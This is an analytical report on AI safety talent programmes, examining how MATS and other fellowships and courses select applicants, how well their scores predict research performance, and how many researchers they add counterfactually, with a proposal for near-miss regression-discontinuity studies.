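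Kairos concluded in early 2026 that the field was shorter of generalists than of researchers, and started the Generator Residency to train generalists. The shortage varies by job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field. But a programme manager has to know the field and its people, and there are still few places to learn that.

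## How do research fellowships select and train people?

MATS, the largest research fellowship in AI safety, had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort. Its records provide most of the detailed evidence on how fellowships choose people.

Kidd, one of MATS's two leaders, said the programme supported 100 fellows twice a year and planned to expand each cohort to 120 and add a third every autumn. The first autumn cohort began on 28 September 2026. If all three cohorts have 120 fellows, MATS will have grown from 200 fellows a year to 360.

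### From application form to offer

Applicants to MATS's winter 2027 cohort had until 6 September 2026 to submit a general form. On it, they chose one or more of seven tracks, such as theory, biosecurity or the empirical track, which covers most experimental work on AI models. They also described their background, wrote two answers of 200 to 600 words, named two referees and took a 20-minute reasoning test.

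Applicants to MATS's empirical track who pass the earlier stage then take one or two central tests. One assesses "research taste" (judgement about research directions), and the other is a coding test of three to five hours. Those who pass apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares this to applying to PhD supervisors, and sets no limit on how many streams a person can apply to.

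Mentors review the applications in October and early November. Many hold interviews or set work tests. MATS has described a work test of about 12 hours for the stream of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. The mentors then rank the applicants they want, the applicants rank the streams, and a matching process uses both lists to give each successful applicant a single offer.

One applicant to an earlier MATS cohort reported spending 22 hours on the application: four on the general form, 13 on questions for particular streams, two on the coding test and three on a work test. The applicant got full marks on the coding test but did not receive an offer. If all 804 people who reached the mentors in summer 2026 had spent that long, they would have spent about 17,700 hours in total, more than a quarter of the time that 126 full-time fellows work in twelve weeks.

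### Ten or twelve weeks of research

MATS has changed its terms with each recent cohort.

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $24,000 |

The compute budget pays for running and training models. Fellows also get travel, housing and weekday meals, and most work in person. MATS's stipend rises from $1,250 a week for the summer 2026 cohort to $1,600 for the winter 2027 cohort. For autumn, MATS also announced a new track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building, which gives non-researchers another option.

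Fellows usually spend the first weeks settling on a project with their mentor, and some abandon their original idea. They meet the mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. MATS (2026) warns applicants that mentors differ in how much they direct the work and how closely they follow technical details. It advises people who want a set curriculum or tasks with well-defined answers to reconsider applying.

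Each fellow also has a research manager, employed by MATS. Research managers meet most fellows and mentors weekly, and might help a fellow whose experiment has stalled, comment on a research plan, or advise on careers and conference submissions. This saves mentors some work, and even a small saving matters when mentors are scarce. In MATS's *Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the median mentor estimated that they got 10% more done because of research management and gained four productive hours.

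Fellows usually submit a research plan about halfway through the twelve-week MATS programme and present a poster at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of six or twelve months. Applicants need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their plan and poster without knowing whose they are. About 75% of fellows continue, and MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply, so nearly all fellows seem to apply. Extensions account for about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS, so the initial programme also serves as a trial for a much longer post.

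Pivotal, a smaller fellowship in London, has a similar structure. It says its summer 2026 round lasted nine weeks and had about 25 fellows, who each met weekly with an outside mentor and, separately, with a research manager. It offers extensions of up to six months and says it accepted about 90% of extension applications from its previous cohort. Astra, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, can have a longer initial term. Weronika Żurek, who wrote *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, spent six months full time on its field-building track. Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places its alumni have gone, so some people use one fellowship to prepare for another.

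### Who got through in summer 2026

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May, shows where applicants dropped out. It has no named author and is not on MATS's website, but it uses application records and mentors' private ratings, so whoever produced it must have had access to MATS's internal data. Its technical notes cite a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding tool, so an AI model probably did part of the work.

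The tables are more reliable than the commentary, which sometimes contradicts them. For example, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* claims that applicants for the compute infrastructure track passed most stages at higher rates than those for the empirical track. Its table shows lower rates at every stage, with offers going to 2.2% of compute infrastructure applicants and 6.4% of empirical applicants. The overall numbers were as follows.

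| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got an interview, work test or other follow-up | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. Mentors had been willing to rank them, so they are the clearest sign that MATS had more acceptable candidates than places. Nobody knows how many of the 615 applicants mentors saw but did not rank could also have done the work.

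Competition for places has increased. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,296 completed applications for the previous cohort and 2,210 for summer 2026, the latter counted before duplicates were removed. Applications rose by 70%, while the planned number of places rose by about 20%.

Language models did most of the early sorting. One removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Models then scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and on the empirical track MATS combined the scores into a composite from 0 to 4:

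composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical score is 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Relevance is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the chosen streams, 0.85 if it comes from an adjacent area and 0.60 if it comes from a distant one.

Suppose a physicist scores 3 for research, 2 for machine learning engineering, 3 for software, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical score is 2.7. If her experience is distant, her composite is 0.90 + 0.945 + 0.45, or about 2.3. With the same skills and directly relevant experience, it would be 2.9. Empirical applicants who reached the mentors averaged 2.46, so the discount for distant experience moves her from well above the average to below it. Relevant experience probably helps in a twelve-week project, but MATS also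 advertises for people whom traditional routes overlook. According to *Are the composite weights right?*, MATS chose the weights by judgement and had not fitted them to data.

The form also asked applicants to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scored each ranking against a reference order. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes this scoring as a check that applicants want to work on safety for the right reasons. The scoring may also favour people who already share the programme's views over people with good reasons to disagree.

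### Do the scores predict good research?

The composite does predict whom mentors choose. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* finds that when one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked are picked at random, the ranked applicant has the higher composite 82% of the time (an AUC of 0.82), where chance would give 50%. This result is partly circular, because most people with low composites never reached a mentor. Among those who did, the AUC is 0.68, so the composite gets about one pair in three wrong.

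The analysis recommends rejecting roughly the bottom third of that group, on the grounds that mentors almost never rank them. The table in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* doesn't support this, since mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest tenth. A cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed about 32 of the 130 ranked applicants. Some of them had probably reached the mentors by special routes, but mentors still wanted them.

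The evidence on how well fellows do research comes from earlier cohorts, because mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows by May. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings of domain skill, research execution, safety knowledge and commitment to the mission.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows |
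|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants with higher coding scores were more likely to get in, but their mentors did not rate them higher. The correlations between coding scores and mentor ratings, weighted by the number of fellows, average about −0.09, with a 95% range of roughly −0.23 to +0.05. The analysis calls this finding robust and recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight.

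That goes further than the evidence allows, because only admitted fellows have ratings. Their coding scores probably vary much less than those of all applicants, which makes any correlation look weaker. If they vary half as much, a correlation of 0.30 among applicants shrinks to about 0.16 among fellows. Admission also biases the comparison, because someone with a poor coding score usually gets in only by being impressive in another way, and may then do as well as a strong coder who is ordinary otherwise. Coding skill could therefore seem useless among fellows even if it matters a good deal among applicants.

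*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* drew the same objection about narrow variation among the people admitted. The reply was that in some terms Yale EA had admitted most of the people it interviewed, so the problem was smaller. That reply doesn't work for MATS, which takes about one applicant in seventeen. MATS's results are a reason not to prefer an excellent coder to a good one, but they don't show that a bad coder would do well. MATS still includes a coding test in its winter 2027 application process.

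Using more of the application improves predictions of mentors' ratings only a little. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines coding scores, education, experience and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together these explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings across the three cohorts. These figures are too high, because a model with many predictors and few people fits some noise. The regressions seem to use five predictors for the first cohort and nine for the others, with 55 to 67 people in each cohort. After the standard adjustment, the figures fall to roughly zero, 24% and 12%.

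Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of success. The four qualities they rate mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that each mentor forms one overall impression. As an outside check, MATS had a take-home exercise designed by Anthropic. For the 87 applicants in *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the composite's correlation with the exercise result was only 0.05. But the plausible range runs from −0.17 to +0.26, and all 87 had already come through strong selection.

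Data on later publications support the scores slightly more. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, models built on application data separate fellows who later published from those who didn't with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. But the models were tested on the same people used to build them, as few as 21 in one cohort, so they would probably do worse on new applicants. Earlier publications were the best predictor, and selecting on them favours people who have already had a chance to do research.

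Other fields also have trouble predicting which applicants will do well. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research, and found that no applicant measure predicted performance in the programme or later research effort. They too could follow only people who had been admitted.

### Different tests choose different people

In summer 2026, 393 applicants on the empirical track took the research-taste test, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite score did, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62, but that the correlation between the two scores was only 0.03. A programme that selected applicants by the test would therefore have admitted a largely different group from one that used the composite, and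 mentors would have liked both groups about equally.

MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools on the test, and their average score was as high as that of the top band of honest applicants. Mentors still ranked three of them.

Nanda's trainees are a more striking case. He selects them through his own process, but 23 of them also applied through the ordinary route. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that nine of the 23 passed the central scoring, and mentors ranked five of those nine. The other 14 failed it, and mentors ranked eight of them. Trainees who passed were therefore no more likely to be ranked than those who failed, although Nanda himself may have done some of the ranking.

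The same page reports on 14 people whom MATS let through by a special route because of their high coding scores. Mentors ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who reached mentors. The two groups had similar average composites, 2.55 and 2.46, so the coding test may have picked up something the composite missed. With only 14 people, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

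### How competitive are fellowships overall?

MATS's offer rate for summer 2026 was 5.7%, within the 4–7% range it has given on its website. Pivotal puts its own rate at about 3% and those of similar programmes at 1–5%, but shows no data. Żurek writes that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, based on research she had not yet published. The figures are broadly consistent, but MATS's 5.7% is the best supported because it comes from a count of applications and is the only one that can be checked.

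These rates are all per application, and many people apply to several programmes. As the number of programmes grows, the chance of getting into at least one can rise even while each programme's acceptance rate falls. The applicant who spent 22 hours applying to MATS also applied to Astra and to ERA, another paid fellowship, and got offers from both. Astra set a five-hour exercise in which applicants tested hypotheses on a given topic and prepared a talk. ERA used recorded answers and then an hour-long interview.

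The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows finishing in 2026 also comes from Żurek, who gives no method for it. MATS can account for at most about 360 of them and Pivotal for far fewer. Part-time programmes such as SPAR take hundreds of people a round, so the total depends heavily on whether it includes them. Anyone who completes two fellowships in the year may also be counted twice. The order of magnitude is plausible, but the estimate is not a count of new full-time researchers.

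Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. These programmes presumably think the next-best applicant would not be worth a mentor's time. They may be right, but leaving places empty requires more confidence in their judgement of applicants than the results from MATS justify.

### How a weak test turns away able people

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship with 50 places, and 100 of them would do excellent research. With a perfect test, the fellowship would fill every place with one of those 100 and reject the other 50 for lack of room.

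If the selection score has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, it explains 25% of the variation, close to the best adjusted result from MATS. If scores and performance also both follow a bell curve, about 19 of the 50 people admitted will be among the excellent 100. The programme rejects the other 81. With only 50 places, even perfect selection would reject 50 excellent candidates, but the other 31 lose their places to weaker ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the programme admits about 12 of the excellent candidates and rejects 88.

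Doubling the number of places from 50 to 100 would add about 13 excellent people to the 19 in the first 50. The extra fellows would be weaker on average, but many would be as good as those already admitted. A programme that could find enough mentors could therefore grow a good deal before running out of able applicants.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. It could be higher among all applicants than among admitted fellows, and mentors learn things from interviews that scores don't capture. Rejected applicants can also apply to other programmes. An excellent applicant with a 19% chance at each of four programmes would have a 57% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. The true chance is lower because programmes look at much of the same evidence, so a weak CV hurts an applicant at all of them.

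*Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* shows that in summer 2026 mentors ranked 15.2% of returning MATS applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but 46% of those ranked. Some had surely improved since their last attempt, and people who came close are more likely to reapply, so not all of them were wrongly rejected the first time. But the figures leave out people who gave up after one rejection. Żurek suggests telling near-misses how close they came and letting other fellowships invite them straight to interview, which would take little effort and might keep some of them in the field.

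## Do the programmes add researchers who would not have come anyway?

Many programmes report how many of their alumni now work in AI safety. To find how many researchers a programme added, one has to subtract those who would have entered the field without it:

researchers added = participants × (share who enter the field − share who would have entered anyway)

Suppose a fellowship trains 100 people and 80 of them work in AI safety a year later. If 60 of those 80 would have done so anyway, the fellowship added 20 researchers, but if 75 would have, it added only five. A programme can count the 80 by looking up its alumni, but it can't observe how many would have entered the field without the fellowship, because they all attended. Evaluators have to estimate that number, either by asking alumni or by following similar people who didn't take part.

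The formula leaves out speed. If the fellowship also brings those 60 people into the field six months early, it gains 30 person-years of work. Over ten years, the 20 added researchers contribute 200 person-years, so the earlier start adds another 15%. Over three years they contribute only 60, so it adds another 50%. Kidd says that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. That goal makes most sense for someone who expects very capable AI within a few years.

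The formula also counts people as added when they take jobs that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist, argues that such a placement moves a person around without enlarging the field. If half of the 20 added researchers had taken such jobs, the field would have gained only ten. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on whether this happens.

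### What MATS alumni report

About 46% of alumni answered a MATS survey from around 2024. Kidd reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. In answer to another question, 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

Only 46 of every 100 alumni answered, and about 36 of those gave the favourable reply. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 54 would have agreed, to 90%, if all of them would have. It is probably below the 78% found among respondents, since people whose research went well have more reason to answer. The 78% also combines "possibly" with "probably", and someone who thinks a paper would most likely have appeared anyway could still choose "possibly". And it covers only papers, so it doesn't show how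 many alumni would have stayed out of the field.

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important result, because people that motivated are the most likely to have reached alignment research some other way. But willingness to work unpaid shows only motivation, and those alumni might still have lacked a mentor without the programme.

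MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 responded. The published results are hard to use. In the table of outcomes, which covers 106 respondents, on average 95% were at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs. Both figures can be right only if at least three quarters of those respondents worked somewhere that counts as both, and the commentary on the results puts the share at safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more. According to the commentary, the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, so the results are best treated as an upper limit on MATS's impact.

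Asked how MATS helped, 32 survey respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills can increase the amount of good research. A CV entry or a reference mainly helps someone win a job over another candidate, although it may also save the employer time. One reader of the audit suggested counting that saving as a benefit, and Thomas-Walters agreed.

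A smaller follow-up covered people who had stayed on for a four-month extension in 2024. MATS reached 18 of the 36 about five months after the extension ended. Eleven were working full time on AI safety and three had no job. Because the other 18 were not reached, the share of all 36 in full-time safety work could have been anywhere from 31% to 81%. A third of those reached were doing independent research, which often depends on short grants. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case where someone who planned to join one had succeeded. One person who got a job at a safety organisation thought they probably would not have got it without MATS.

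Counting only the researchers a programme adds can understate its effect. Kidd quotes Marius Hobbhahn as saying that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Hobbhahn already had a grant for safety research before he joined MATS, so by the formula MATS added no researcher in his case. But if he is right, it added an organisation that now employs other researchers. A programme's total effect may depend heavily on a few such people, which would not be visible in an average over all alumni.

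### Where fellows go

Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, Pivotal, ERA and GovAI, which trains people in AI governance. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, he reports that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He says MATS's figure for its own alumni is similar.

Clay calls the 80% figure directional. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and told a reader that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and had been "eyeballing it a bit". His sample also includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have returned to ordinary software engineering have less reason to mention it, so the true share is probably lower.

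Clay also estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, though he had not broken this down by company or role. People dispute whether those jobs help or harm, but a programme that wants to enlarge AI safety shouldn't count them as additions to the field.

Clay's data on repeat fellowships are firmer, because they need less judgement.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
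|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The share who went on to another fellowship will rise, since some people in the data were still in their first. Clay thinks it is inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows do a second programme at about the same level. A commenter disagreed, arguing that some people need three months of support to change careers and others need six. We can't tell from the figures who is right, but only a minority of fellows seem to do the "fellowship hopping" that puzzled Roman.

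Credit is harder to divide when one person attends several programmes. One person who commented on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* had left a job and spent four months at the camp learning skills and working on a project, while also taking BlueDot's alignment course. They then did two phases of MATS and about a year of independent research. If each programme was necessary, each could correctly count this person as a researcher it added. Adding the programmes' totals would then count one person as three researchers, and dividing each programme's budget by its own total would make all three look cheaper than they are. A funder deciding whether to close one programme can use that programme's figure, but estimating the cost of the whole route requires counting the person once and adding the three costs together.

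### Courses and bootcamps

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, an unusually detailed account of one early course, reports 450 applications and 342 offers. BlueDot judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 people offered places were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, its web searches and an alumni survey had found 123 working on it roughly full time, an increase of 105.

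BlueDot found that 85 of the 105 had already said they wanted to enter the field and had tentative plans to do so, and it credits the course only with speeding them up. The other 20 had expressed no such interest when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. It put the cost at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in all.

| Whom the course is credited with | People | Cost for each |
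|---|---|---|
| Everyone working in AI safety afterwards | 123 | £1,200 |
| Those who were not working in it before | 105 | £1,400 |
| Those with no earlier plan to enter it | 20 | £7,500 |

The last row is the fairest of the three, but it could be wrong in either direction. If "most" of the 20 means only 11, the cost rises to nearly £14,000 each. But plans often fail, and if a fifth of the 85 would have given up without the course, it added 37 people at about £4,100 each. ChatGPT, which came out between the two dates and made AI risk far more prominent, may also have drawn in some of the 20. BlueDot could test this by looking up the 108 applicants who got no offer, using the same searches it ran on the 342.

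BlueDot's more recent claims are less informative than the 2022 account, which gave readers enough detail to check such things. Thomas-Walters found that BlueDot claimed 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role or explaining how it arrived at the figure. BlueDot also says that hundreds of the more than 10,000 people it has trained now work in the field, whereas a quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500. The two claims may be compatible, because not everyone who starts a course graduates and recent graduates have had little time to find work.

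Arb Research reached a similar result for AI Safety Camp, in an assessment that the camp's organisers commissioned. It tried to estimate the share of participants who became safety researchers because of the camp. Four survey respondents reported this effect, which would be 1.6% of the 249 participants if no one else was converted. Arb Research thought the rate among respondents alone was probably too high, because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer. It considered 7.9% the most reasonable of its estimates and expected future camps to convert 5–10% of participants. BlueDot's 20 are about 6% of the people it made offers to. Both figures rely on participants' own accounts, so the agreement may mean little, but they are far below the shares of alumni that programmes usually advertise.

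The camp's organisers proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year. With a hypothetical 100 participants and a conversion rate of 5–10%, each added researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000.

ARENA's reports follow participants only to the last day of the bootcamp. At the end of its seventh round, in early 2026, four of the 29 participants were in hiring processes for technical safety jobs, one of whom credited ARENA with the opportunity. Most of the others were applying for such jobs or planned to. ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety, and it advertises mainly where people already know the field. Participants rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 8.3 out of 10 before the round and 8.7 afterwards. Most had evidently made up their minds before they arrived, though ARENA may well have made them better engineers or got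 them into work sooner.

ML4Good published its impact assessment because of the audit. ML4Good's staff say the assessment includes the survey's response rate, the full cost per outcome and an attempt to allow for people who didn't reply. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good hopes to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort.

Nobody has published enough data to calculate MATS's cost per added researcher, which depends heavily on how many fellows would not otherwise have entered the field. Under its winter 2027 terms, the stipend and compute budget together come to $43,200 per fellow. Those two items would cost $216,000 per added researcher if a cohort added 20 researchers per 100 fellows, and $864,000 if it added five. These figures exclude housing, staff and the mentors' time.

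### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco, published cost-effectiveness models that use a different method. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

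The model adds up each participant's expected research over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = type of researcher × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt, from year 0 to year 60

The post estimates QARYs with and without the programme, and the difference is the benefit. In its simple example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, so each is expected to contribute 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Without the programme, they would do research with no relevance to safety, which counts as zero. The programme therefore produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

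The full version replaces these round numbers with estimates. It counts a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one, so a bootcamp graduate who becomes a research engineer adds very little. Research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, because the modellers think early work shapes a young field more. A year of research done eight years from now is worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of a year done today.

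| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| For comparison, one year of an outstanding scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

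A QARY is not the same as an ordinary year of work, as the last row shows. The hypothetical scientist has ten times the average ability and works on hidden flaws planted in models, a subject the Center rates ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. One year of this scientist's work is worth 100 QARYs before small deductions for time and productivity. The student group's 50 QARYs are therefore worth less than one such year, and they don't represent 50 new researchers.

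The post calls its inputs, which came from practitioners and the Center's staff, "first-pass guesses". The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to contribute. The most contentious input is relevance, where the difference between two plausible views could change the final impact a thousandfold. In the Center's companion model of programmes for professionals, a $5,200 social event at the NeurIPS conference produces 150 QARYs, three times as many as the student group. The event may have been good value, but nobody observed what the guests would have worked on without it.

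These models are useful for finding out which assumptions matter. The discount rate, for example, has a huge effect on the totals but usually little effect on the ranking of the student programmes. The exception is the student group, which comes first if research is very urgent, because some of its members are already PhD students and will produce work sooner. But the models can't show how many researchers a programme adds, because the share who would have come anyway is one of their inputs, and the one for which the programmes have the least evidence.

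### Applicants just above and just below the line

Comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed out could give a better estimate of that share. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. An applicant with 69 is probably about as able and as keen as one with 70, but doesn't get a place. If applicants just above the cutoff are much more likely to work in AI safety later than those just below it, the fellowship is the most likely reason.

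Even among applicants close to the cutoff, higher scorers may do slightly better for reasons other than the programme. A regression discontinuity design allows for this by estimating the trend on each side of the cutoff and measuring the jump at the cutoff itself. Suppose the cutoff is 70, and 60% of applicants who scored around 67 later work in the field, compared with 75% of those who scored around 72. If the share rises by one percentage point per mark on both sides, the trends give 63% for rejected applicants and 73% for admitted ones at a score of 70. The estimated effect is this 10-point gap, not the raw difference of 15 points.

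None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited has published such a comparison, or any other that uses people who didn't take part. Only two publish the response rate of the survey behind their claims. Yet the programmes that reject most applicants already have what they need for the comparison. They have applicants' scores and contact details, and outcomes are largely visible on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. The method is standard in other fields. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt used near-misses in 2018 to study early-career research grants, and other researchers have done the same for a start-up accelerator.

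It works best if scores near the line are poor predictors of who will do well, and some evidence suggests they are. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's later assessment of 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings shifted by well over a point on a ten-point scale, and the two people who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

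The main practical obstacle is small numbers. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026. By a standard calculation, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 80 people in each to detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share working in AI safety, and about 360 in each to detect a rise from 60% to 70%. One cohort would reveal only a very large effect, so MATS would have to combine several years of data or pool its data with other programmes. MATS's mentors also rank their own applicants, so the admission cutoff differs between streams.

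Many near-misses will have gone to another fellowship. This would make fellowships as a whole look less useful than they are, but it would not distort an estimate of what a single programme contributes, since its applicants do have those alternatives. Programmes would also have to deal with privacy, because applicants gave their details for selection, not research. Thomas-Walters suggests getting fresh consent or documenting a legitimate interest, and adding a tick-box to future application forms.

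Someone who works with ML4Good raised a more basic objection. In their view, a camp of 15 is run mostly for its three best participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th would leave those three out. Thomas-Walters answered a similar worry from another reader by arguing that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found a job without help. Both points are reasonable. An outstanding person who would have come anyway does not increase the number of researchers, but bringing that person in a year earlier could be worth more than several ordinary recruits. A near-miss study could measure how much sooner ordinary fellows find work, but not the effect on the very best.

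When another commenter proposed choosing some fellows by lottery, Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose whom to work with, that every cohort matters if advanced AI is close, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they have much less force against checking what became of applicants MATS has already turned down. That would take none of the mentors' time, and the 18 months passed long ago for the early cohorts. Kidd says that MATS is working on a new impact analysis and that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal studies of MATS's impact, but Coefficient Giving has not published them.

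Studying applicants who narrowly missed a place would be most useful for decisions about growth, because they are the people a programme would admit if it had a few more places. As MATS expands, its funders most need to know whether the additional fellows would have entered the field anyway. The best available evidence is what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected in earlier cohorts.

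## Why is it hard to get a job in a field that says it lacks talent?

One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 interview study. The study also includes accounts of posts that stay empty for months. It draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruiting and developing staff.

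An employer may receive many applications but few usable ones. Recruiters described CVs that matched the advert too closely to be genuine, and applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. One organisation found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. But one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who immediately looked qualified, so weak applications can't be the whole explanation.

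### Too few people to supervise

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical safety. He concluded that organisations have many talented juniors to choose from but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation with money to hire may still be unable to grow.

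Organisations look for people who can work with almost no help from the start, usually experienced researchers. They also need to avoid hiring mistakes. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. Interviews, qualifications and even published papers count for less. Ordinary academic references count for very little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

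A fellowship helps partly because a mentor sees the fellow work for three months and can then vouch for them. Some of Teichman's interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 juniors, individual ratings changed considerably, so employers may also trust mentors' judgement too much.

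Posts also stay empty for reasons other than the supervision shortage. Some large organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. Frontier labs also separate safety research from building safety measures into products. They fill most of the product jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's code, and a research fellowship is poor preparation for those jobs.

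MATS has an interest in these conclusions because it trains more junior researchers than any other fellowship and employs research managers to support their mentors. Teichman's report calls fellowships crucial for hiring, recommends that mentors write standard evaluations of their fellows, and ends with an appeal for donations to MATS. It also summarises impressions from organisations that MATS chose, and seldom gives the number of interviewees who held a view. However, its forecast that organisations will need fewer juniors does not serve MATS's interests.

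Other evidence partly supports Teichman. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also found that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently, though it too ends by recommending BlueDot's own course. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is more encouraging. Several of the leaders Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed said that a course or fellowship could be enough for people who also had either talent or one to three years of relevant experience. However, they excluded technical research, the work most fellowships prepare people for.

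### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS also argues that many applicants have the wrong skills for the available jobs. Its earlier study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), drew on 31 interviews and sorted researchers into three types. The last column comes from the 2025 interviews.

| Type | What they do | Demand in 2024 | Demand in late 2025, and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
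| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly, usually within an existing research agenda, and learns from each one | First choice of frontier labs and small organisations | Still the most wanted, but AI will do more of the routine experiments |
| Connector | Links experiments to theory and develops new research agendas | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years |
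| Amplifier | Knows enough to do research but contributes most by managing people and projects or communicating | First choice of organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Rising, especially in governance |

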